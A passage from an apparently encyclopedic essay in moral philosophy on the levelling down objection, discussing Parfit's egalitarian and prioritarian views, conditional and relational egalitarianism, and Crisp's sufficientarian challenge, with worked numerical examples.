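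Gustafsson's argument is damaging to anyone who wants to add up the gaps and keep *k* the same for populations of every size. It is less damaging to moderates who let *k* fall as the population grows, which amounts to averaging when the populations compared are the same size. They can still hold a distinctive but more limited view. With twenty people, *k* must be below 1/19, or about 0.053. Suppose ten are at 70 and ten at 200. Compared with everyone at 100, the total is 700 higher and there are a hundred gaps of 130, so this outcome is worse only if *k* is above about 0.054. Moderates therefore narrowly fail to get the verdict they wanted in Parfit's example. If the worse-off half were at 60 instead, the threshold would fall to about 0.043, and moderates could consistently say that the unequal outcome was worse.

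### Equality that counts only when someone gains

Some egalitarians agree with the critics that nothing about levelling down is good, but deny that their view implies that something is. In 2001, Andrew Mason defended a view of this kind, that equality has value in itself but only when it benefits someone. Temkin mentions the position without adopting it, and credits Andrew Williams with suggesting the name "conditional" for it.

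As Temkin explains, Shelly Kagan and F. M. Kamm have both argued that a feature that matters for its own sake can still matter in some settings and not in others. Kamm calls this the Principle of Contextual Interaction. Many people think that pleasure is good in itself, for example, but that a torturer's enjoyment of his victim's pain has no value at all, rather than some value that the cruelty outweighs. In the same way, everyone's being blind might cancel the value of equality instead of outweighing it.

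But the idea that values depend on context does not explain why equality should matter only when somebody gains. In the torturer's case, we can explain the dependence by pointing to what he is enjoying. A conditional egalitarian might say that equality matters only for people's sake, so it cannot matter when nobody gains. But this reason applies just as well when somebody does gain. Suppose that one person rises from 100 to 140 while another falls from 200 to 140. The gain is good for the first person, but conditional egalitarians think that the outcome is also better because it is more equal, and this further value is not good for anybody. Someone who can accept such a value here has no obvious reason to find it incredible in the case of levelling down.

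The condition also has odd results. If two people are at 100 and 200, lowering the better-off person to 100 does not improve the outcome in any respect. But if both end up at 100.1, someone has benefited, so removing the gap of 100 counts in full. A conditional egalitarian could avoid this jump by making the value of equality depend on how much the worse off gain, but this would shift the view away from equality and towards benefits to the worse off.

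Conditional egalitarians face a further difficulty when we compare three outcomes. Suppose the same two people could be at A (50, 50), B (80, 40) or C (50, 100). A is more equal than B and benefits the second person, so it is better with regard to equality. B is more equal than C, with a gap of 40 instead of 50, and benefits the first person, so it too is better with regard to equality. Yet A is not better than C in this respect, because nobody is better off in A than in C. We normally expect that if A is better than B in some respect, and B is better than C in the same respect, then A is better than C in that respect. A conditional egalitarian has to give this up, or say that equality does not provide a single respect in which we can rank outcomes.

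Christiano and Braynen (2008), in *Inequality, injustice and levelling down*, try to avoid the objection by changing what the principle of equality requires. They contrast a purely structural principle, which concerns only the pattern of distribution, with what they call a common good conception of equality. On this conception, the principle of equality itself favours states in which everyone is better off over states in which everyone is worse off, so they argue that it does not imply levelling down.

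This is better motivated than a condition added to a structural principle. Gustafsson reports that Joseph Raz thought it implausible that distributing something equally could have intrinsic value if that thing was neither good nor bad. Nobody cares, for example, whether people have equal numbers of freckles. If we care about equality in well-being partly because well-being is good, it would be strange to hold a principle on which everyone being at 50 is as satisfactory as everyone being at 150.

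However, a preference for outcomes in which everyone is better off does not settle the standard case, where the sighted lose their sight and the blind stay as they were. For that, the principle must also favour an outcome that is better for some people and worse for none, even if it is less equal. A critic can then ask whether the gap between the sighted and the blind is still bad. If it is bad but outweighed by the benefits of sight, the view is pluralism under another name, and levelling down is again better in one respect. If the gap is not bad at all in this case, the principle's defenders must explain why it is bad in others. A common good conception gives a good reason for not wanting equality regardless of what is lost, but that alone does not settle whether levelling down is better in one respect.

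### Equality and how people live together

Egalitarians may have been wrong to suppose that a pattern of well-being matters in itself. O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, calls that ideal "merely arithmetic" and finds it hard to see why anyone should care about it. O'Neill instead proposes Non-Intrinsic egalitarianism, which holds that inequality is bad because it stigmatises people as inferior, puts some under the domination of others, weakens self-respect, encourages servility, and damages fraternal relations in a society. On this view, we should care how well off people are compared with one another because large differences almost always have these effects.

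O'Neill's view does not fit either of Parfit's labels. It is not telic, because O'Neill denies that inequality is bad in itself. It is not deontic either, because he thinks inequality can be bad whatever caused it. A famine or an earthquake, for example, can also leave some people at the mercy of others. But inequality can be bad in these ways only between people who can affect each other, so O'Neill sees no egalitarian reason to regret that Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than we are, although we can regret that they suffered.

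To test the levelling down objection, O'Neill imagines an affluent but class-ridden society, with half the people at 100 and half at 150, which becomes a classless society with everyone at 99. Everyone is worse off overall, but the servility and domination have gone. O'Neill thinks this is clearly better in one way, which seems plausible. In the most realistic version of the example, though, some people also benefit in some respects, because they gain self-respect or no longer have to defer to others. That version therefore doesn't test the hardest form of the objection, in which nobody gains in any respect.

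O'Neill therefore considers a version in which the change is not better for anyone in any way. Even then, he thinks, relations between equals may have a value that does not consist in benefits to particular people. In a further version, these relations do not improve either. Half the people in a society are at 150 and half at 100, and one group oppresses the other. Later everyone is at 75, and the two groups take turns oppressing each other. O'Neill sees nothing good in this change. He thinks telic egalitarians must call it an improvement in one way, and he finds that claim unintelligible. They might reply that people who take turns being oppressed are still unequal at any given time, so the change does not fully achieve equality. But if everyone became equally badly off at every moment, and their relations were no better, O'Neill would still see no value in the change.

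In the pure case, O'Neill agrees with the critics of telic egalitarianism, but he denies that the objection gives us an independent reason to reject the view. If we had good reasons to think inequality bad in itself, he argues, we could accept the implication and point out that equality is not the only value. Without such reasons, we should reject telic egalitarianism anyway. This argument seems too quick, because we often test a principle by its implications in particular cases, and an implication that is very hard to believe can show that our reasons for the principle were weaker than we thought. Many people find it plausible that undeserved inequality is bad in itself until they consider levelling down.

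Brown (2014), in *What should egalitarians believe if they really are egalitarian?*, challenges O'Neill's assumption that he can defend all the claims that make up his position. In related work, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2021) discusses relational egalitarians, who care more about whether people relate to each other as equals than about how much each of them has. He distinguishes telic and deontic versions of their view, as Parfit did for views about distribution, and suggests that the telic version may be less vulnerable to the levelling down objection. O'Neill's classless society shows why that might be so, since we can easily see something good in the end of domination even when it leaves people poorer. This helps egalitarians who value certain relationships, but it doesn't support the claim that it would be in one way better if a disaster brought a distant people, with whom we have no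 relations, down to our level.

### Ought we ever to level down?

O'Neill denies that deontic egalitarians escape the objection, because critics can restate it in terms of reasons for action. They can say it would be absurd to think we could have a reason to bring about equality if this made everybody worse off. Deontic egalitarians who think justice gives us a duty to promote equal distributions may have to accept such a reason. They could avoid this by limiting the duty, as Parfit does, to cases where the worse off benefit. O'Neill calls the restricted view a peculiar and rather attenuated form of egalitarianism, but this is a weak argument against it. It isn't strange to think that the worse off have a claim to be helped but no claim to see others harmed.

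Telic egalitarians who are also consequentialists face a similar objection. They believe that we ought to do whatever makes the outcome best, so critics can say they are committed to thinking that we sometimes ought to level down. They usually reply by taking the moderate view. O'Brien (2018), in *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection*, argues that this reply is inadequate because four claims cannot all be true: levelling down is impermissible, the standard form of pluralist egalitarian consequentialism is correct, inequality has more than trivial importance, and the most plausible measures of its badness are right.

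In Gustafsson's example, one person is better off than a million others. If we add up the gaps between that person and each of the others, and give inequality any real weight, bringing that person down will make the outcome better overall. A consequentialist must then say that we ought to do it. O'Brien recommends giving up consequentialism. An egalitarian who did so could say that harming the fortunate person would be wrong even though the outcome would be better, just as many people think it wrong to kill one person to save several others.

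This is a good reply to the charge that egalitarians would have us blind people, but it does not help with natural disasters. If an egalitarian keeps the additive measure and still gives inequality substantial weight, they must regard a storm that takes away the fortunate person's one extra unit of well-being as good on balance, not merely in one respect.

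## Is the objection a good reason to give priority to the worse off instead?

Nagel thought it more urgent to benefit the handicapped child by moving to the city, even though the healthy child would gain more from the suburb, because the handicapped child was worse off. Parfit asks whether helping this child would be just as urgent if the child had no better-off sibling. He suspects that Nagel would say yes. If so, Nagel's reason cannot be that the move narrows a gap between the children, since helping the handicapped child would be just as urgent without one.

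Parfit's Priority View holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, where "worse off" means at a lower absolute level. He compares this to the way people at high altitudes find it harder to breathe. They are higher up than other people, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, a benefit to someone at level 10 matters just as much whether everyone else is at 10 or at 100. Prioritarians can still say it is bad that some people are worse off, but they mean worse off than those people might have been, not worse off than others.

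Temkin had described a view of this kind in 1983. He called it "extended humanitarianism", because humanitarians mainly want to relieve suffering and this view extends their concern to people at every level. As far as Temkin knows, Parfit first used his own name for it in an unpublished manuscript of 1989. In his 1991 lecture Parfit called people who hold the view "Prioritarians", and Temkin calls the view "prioritarianism", though he admits the word is inelegant. In his notes, Parfit also credits several earlier writers, including Raz, who wrote that what we really care about is "the hunger of the hungry, the need of the needy".

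### The formula

Prioritarians usually define the value of an outcome as the sum of *f*(*w*) over all the people in it, where *w* is a person's well-being and *f* is a function that always rises as *w* rises, but ever more slowly. Parfit compares this with the familiar point that an extra sum of money usually benefits a rich person less than a poor one. Prioritarians make a similar claim about well-being itself, that each further unit still counts, but for less. Unlike the point about money, which has exceptions, the prioritarian claim is a moral principle that always holds.

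The formula does not settle how much priority the worse off should get. That depends on how sharply *f* bends. Nagel's children are at 20 and 10 in the city and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. If *f* is the logarithm of *w*, we can compare the products of the levels, since adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the levels. The suburb is then better, with 225 against 200. If *f* is −1/*w*, which bends more sharply, the city comes out slightly better, with −0.150 against about −0.151.

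Levelling down, however, lowers the sum on every version of the view. It reduces at least one person's well-being and increases nobody's. Because *f* always rises with *w*, at least one term in the sum falls and none rises. This is true whatever the size of the population, and the sum has no separate term for equality that could improve.

The formula is safer here than Parfit's wording. Weber (2014) points out in *Prioritarianism* that we could read "benefits matter more the worse off people are" as an instruction to multiply a person's whole gain or loss by a weight that depends on where that person starts. On this reading, levelling down can look like an improvement if it happens in two steps. Suppose the weight per unit is 12 for a person who starts at 9, 10 for one who starts at 10, 8 for one who starts at 12 and 1 for one who starts at 20. Three people are at (12, 10, 10).

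- **Step one** takes them to (10, 9, 20). The losses count for 16 and 10, and the gain counts for 100, so this is an improvement.
- **Step two** takes them to (10, 10, 10). The gain counts for 12 and the loss for 10, so this is an improvement too.

Yet the two steps together only bring the first person down from 12 to 10. This cannot happen if we sum *f*(*w*), because a rise from 10 to 20 then counts exactly as much as a fall from 20 to 10.

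### Two ways out

Telic egalitarians who find the objection convincing have to give up the claim that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit thinks they can keep part of their view by becoming deontic egalitarians, who aim for equality for reasons of justice rather than to make the outcome better, or by adopting the priority view.

He tests both on what he calls the Divided World. Two halves of humanity are unaware of each other, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. Either one half is at 100 and the other at 200, or everyone is at 140. The unequal state has the higher average, 150, but we may still believe the equal state is better. A telic egalitarian can explain this belief by saying the inequality is bad in itself.

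A deontic egalitarian cannot call the equal state better. Neither group has wronged the other, so there is no injustice, and the deontic view provides no other basis for comparing the two states. Parfit also imagines that we are about to share out some resources equally when a gust of wind snatches them and scatters them unevenly. Someone who believes only that we should distribute equally *if* we distribute has no reason to collect the resources and share them out again. Many people who care about equality would want to say that we do have a reason to.

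The priority view can support the equal state. In a move to 140, each person in the worse-off half gains 40 and each person in the better-off half loses 60, but the gains count for more because they come at lower levels. Whether they count for enough depends on *f*. If *f* is log *w*, the unequal state is still narrowly better, because 100 × 200 is 20,000 and 140 × 140 is only 19,600. If *f* is −1/*w*, the equal state is better, because it totals about −0.0143 and the unequal state totals −0.0150. People who adopt the priority view to keep their belief about the Divided World must therefore give quite strong priority to the worse off, and accept what this implies in other cases.

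Parfit mentions another advantage of the priority view in his later defence of it. Egalitarians must say how bad different patterns of inequality are, but prioritarians need no measure of inequality, so Gustafsson's problem about one fortunate person in a huge population does not arise for them.

Even if the objection refutes telic egalitarianism, we would need further arguments to get to Parfit's version of the priority view, because these two views are not the only options. Buchak (2023), for example, offers relative prioritarianism to people who think equal distributions are better, but not because inequality is itself bad.

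### The letter and the spirit

In *Equality, Priority and Person-Affecting Value*, Persson (2001) takes Parfit to reject telic egalitarianism because it conflicts with the Person-affecting Claim, Parfit's near equivalent of the Slogan. Prioritarians can accept this claim, at least when we know what will happen, since on their view nothing improves unless someone benefits. But Persson argues that they violate its spirit.

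In Temkin's reconstruction of the argument, people presumably accept the Slogan because they think that what makes an outcome better is what it does for the people in it. If so, they should also think that a change improves an outcome only to the extent that it benefits people, taken together. Suppose we can raise one person from 100 to 110 or another from 200 to 210. Each would gain 10, so on this view the two changes should be equally good. Prioritarians think the first is better, so they too judge outcomes by something more than how much people benefit. Temkin concludes that it would be a mistake to prefer their view to egalitarianism because of the person-affecting spirit of the levelling down objection, though he is not completely sure what to make of the argument.

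Persson's argument shows that prioritarians cannot claim to care only about the amount of benefit, but they may not need to claim this. Someone can consistently believe that every improvement must benefit somebody and that some benefits matter more than others of the same size. When prioritarians give extra weight to the person at 100, they give it to a benefit that person actually receives, whereas levelling down benefits nobody. Parfit also denies that the objection assumes any person-affecting claim, and a prioritarian who rejects levelling down based on the case alone can say the same.

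*In Defense of Priority and Equality* (2015) argues that prioritarians, like egalitarians, must reject the principle of personal good and will sometimes recommend things that are better for no one, so they cannot use the levelling down objection against egalitarians. This happens in cases of risk. In one of Parfit's examples, one of two strangers, Tom and Ted, is at 10 and the other is at 80, and each is equally likely to be the one at 10. We can raise whoever is at 10 to 20, or whoever is at 80 to 91. The first option gives each of them an even chance of 20 or 80, which averages 50. The second gives each an even chance of 10 or 91, which averages 50.5. Prioritarians would choose the first, although it gives both Tom and Ted slightly worse prospects.

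Parfit replies that we know this act will actually be better for one of the two people, the one who is worse off. That is a good reply, since levelling down is not actually better for anyone. But it does not help when only one person is involved. Weber describes a case from Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, in which a young adult will soon develop either a slight or a very severe impairment, with equal probability. She can have a treatment for only one of them, must have it before anyone knows which she will develop, and is indifferent between the two treatments. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that a stranger choosing for her should be indifferent too, while prioritarians must favour the treatment for the severe impairment. O'Neill defends the prioritarian answer by saying that two treatments can be equally valuable to her but not from an impartial point of view. That may be right, but it takes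 prioritarians further from the thought that outcomes matter only because of how good or bad they are for people.

### Better in respect of equality?

Some critics go further and argue that levelling down is an objection to the priority view itself. Campbell Brown (2003), in *Giving Up Levelling Down*, complains that the objection depends on the idea of being "better in this or that respect", which nobody had analysed. As Weber summarises it, Brown's analysis is roughly that one outcome is better than another in some respect if it would be better all things considered were there no other relevant differences between them.

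We can apply this test by holding total well-being fixed. Prioritarians think that (150, 150) is better than (100, 200). The totals are the same, so the first outcome seems to be better because it is more equal. On Brown's analysis, prioritarians must then say that more equal outcomes are better in respect of equality, including those reached by levelling down. Brown concludes that anyone who wants to press the objection must find a better analysis or give the objection up.

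Weber replies that prioritarians do not value equality for its own sake, so they do not count a levelled-down outcome as better. One could also question whether the test isolates equality, because the two outcomes have the same total but differ in how well off each person is, and that is the difference that matters to a prioritarian.

Weber gives a similar answer to a later argument of Persson's, which is that levelling down removes the benefits that matter least and so raises the average moral value of those that remain. Weber points out that levelling down might also raise the percentage of people who like scrambled eggs. That would not be a problem for prioritarians, because they care about the total value of benefits, not about that percentage or the average value. Porter (2011), in *Prioritarianism and the Levelling Down Objection*, points out that Persson's argument assumes that anyone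 who is indifferent to changes in the average value must also be indifferent to changes in the overall value. Prioritarians seem to have no reason to accept this assumption.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, offers a more interesting challenge. He distinguishes the way someone ranks outcomes from their reasons for ranking them that way, and argues that some egalitarians and prioritarians may have the same ranking for different reasons. This is possible because we can rewrite a prioritarian ranking as average well-being minus a term for inequality. To do so, we find the level at which everyone's being equally well off would be exactly as good as the actual outcome. The inequality term is the difference between the average and that level. If *f* is log *w*, the figures for levelling (100, 200) down to (100, 100) are these:

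| Outcome | Average | Equally good equal level | Inequality term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 200 | 150 | about 141.4 | about 8.6 |
| 100, 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The overall value of the outcome falls from about 141.4 to 100. But the inequality term also falls, from 8.6 to zero, which looks like an improvement in one respect.

A prioritarian can answer that anyone can split a number into two parts. For two people, the utilitarian's total is twice the higher level minus the gap between them. For (100, 200), that is 400 minus 100. Levelling down removes this gap too, and nobody thinks this shows that utilitarians value equality. Fleurbaey's distinction still matters, because an egalitarian could care about the average and about inequality, and measure inequality by the corresponding part of the prioritarian's number. The two would then agree about every pair of outcomes in which we know how well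 off everyone would be. The levelling down objection would apply to the egalitarian's reasons but give us no grounds for changing the ranking.

In a paper also called *Equality versus Priority*, Broome (2015) defends the distinction as useful. He agrees that both views give value to equality, but prioritarian value is additively separable, so we can work out what each person's well-being contributes without knowing how anyone else fares. Suppose that one of two people rises from 100 to 140. On the priority view, the outcome improves by *f*(140) − *f*(100), however well off the other person is. For an egalitarian who subtracts half the gap between them from their total, the improvement depends on the other person's level. If the other person is at 200, the rise narrows the gap and adds 60 to the score, but if the other person is at 100, it opens a gap and adds only 20.

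Broome also argues that in some cases egalitarians must prefer one of two options that prioritarians must think equally good. A coin toss can illustrate this. In the first option, the coin decides whether two people are both at 100 or both at 200. In the second, it decides which of them is at 100 and which is at 200. Each person has the same chances either way, and the expected sum of *f*(*w*) is the same, so a prioritarian who goes by that sum will be indifferent. An egalitarian who wants to avoid unequal outcomes will prefer the first option. If Broome is right, the distinction between the views isn't only about people's reasons, although this disagreement has nothing to do with levelling down.

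Broome also doubts whether the prioritarian view is intelligible. Parfit had discussed a similar doubt in 2012. A sceptic may say that if a benefit to a badly off person does more to improve the outcome, it just is a larger benefit. Parfit observed that this argument would undermine egalitarianism as well, because egalitarians also think that a smaller benefit can do more to improve an outcome.

### What an egalitarian would lose

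Whether egalitarians should adopt the priority view instead depends on what they cared about in the first place. Parfit thinks some people who speak of equality would lose nothing by switching. Richard Norman wrote that the aim of giving extra resources to the ill or handicapped is that everybody should, as far as possible, have an equally worthwhile life. Parfit suggests leaving out "equally", since we could also make lives equally worthwhile by levelling down, which cannot be what Norman meant. But G. A. Cohen thought the purpose of egalitarianism is to eliminate involuntary disadvantage, by which he meant being worse off than others, and that purpose cannot be restated in terms of priority.

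Temkin, an egalitarian of Cohen's kind, thinks that prioritarianism is plausible in its own right but is not concerned with equality at all. Prioritarians would welcome vast gains for the very best off, as long as these did not come at the expense of the worse off. They also cannot explain why some egalitarians feel guilt or shame at faring better than others. A prioritarian who is well off can regret that other people's lives go badly, but can regret about their own life only that it isn't better still. The priority view also doesn't express the thought that it is unfair for some people to be blind while others can see, so anyone who has this thought and adopts the view to avoid the objection would be giving the thought up.

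Roger Crisp accepts the levelling down objection but does not adopt the priority view. In his Beverly Hills case, which he restates in *Egalitarianism and Compassion* (2003), we can give fine wine to 10 Rich people, raising each from 80 to 82, or to 10,000 Super-rich people, raising each from 90 to 92. Crisp thinks it absurd that justice should require us to benefit the Rich rather than the Super-rich.

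Most prioritarians would agree with Crisp about what to do. If *f* is log *w*, each Rich person's gain counts for only about 12 per cent more than each Super-rich person's, and there are a thousand times as many Super-rich. But Crisp goes further and concludes that once people are well enough off, being worse off than someone else gives them no priority. He therefore rejects both egalitarianism and the priority view, and holds that the worse off have a special claim only below the level at which a life is sufficiently good.

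Temkin suspects that the example misleads us. The names make us think of money, and we may assume that film stars who earn one million dollars a picture are no worse off than those who earn twenty. Crisp concedes that the names are unfortunate, but insists that his figures stand for well-being and that his judgement stays the same. Even so, it is hard to keep in mind that the Rich have worse lives, and we can easily mistake a difference of 12 per cent for no difference.

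Temkin gives an example in which his daughters Andrea and Becky both have excellent lives, but Andrea is slightly better off and also luckier. She finds a $20 bill on her walk every week, and Becky never does. If Temkin were out with them and saw the bill first, he would hide it with his foot and arrange for Becky to find it, because he thinks this would be fairer. Crisp denies that Becky has any claim of justice to the money. He then supposes that Temkin cannot get the bill to Becky, but can kick it into a stream before Andrea picks it up. On Temkin's view there is some reason to kick it, which Crisp cannot accept.

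A prioritarian can agree with Temkin about the first version, because an equal benefit matters more if it goes to Becky, and with Crisp about the second, because kicking the bill away benefits nobody. If both judgements are right, the worse off still have priority when their lives are already good. Crisp replies that Becky should have the money simply because she would get more enjoyment from finding it.
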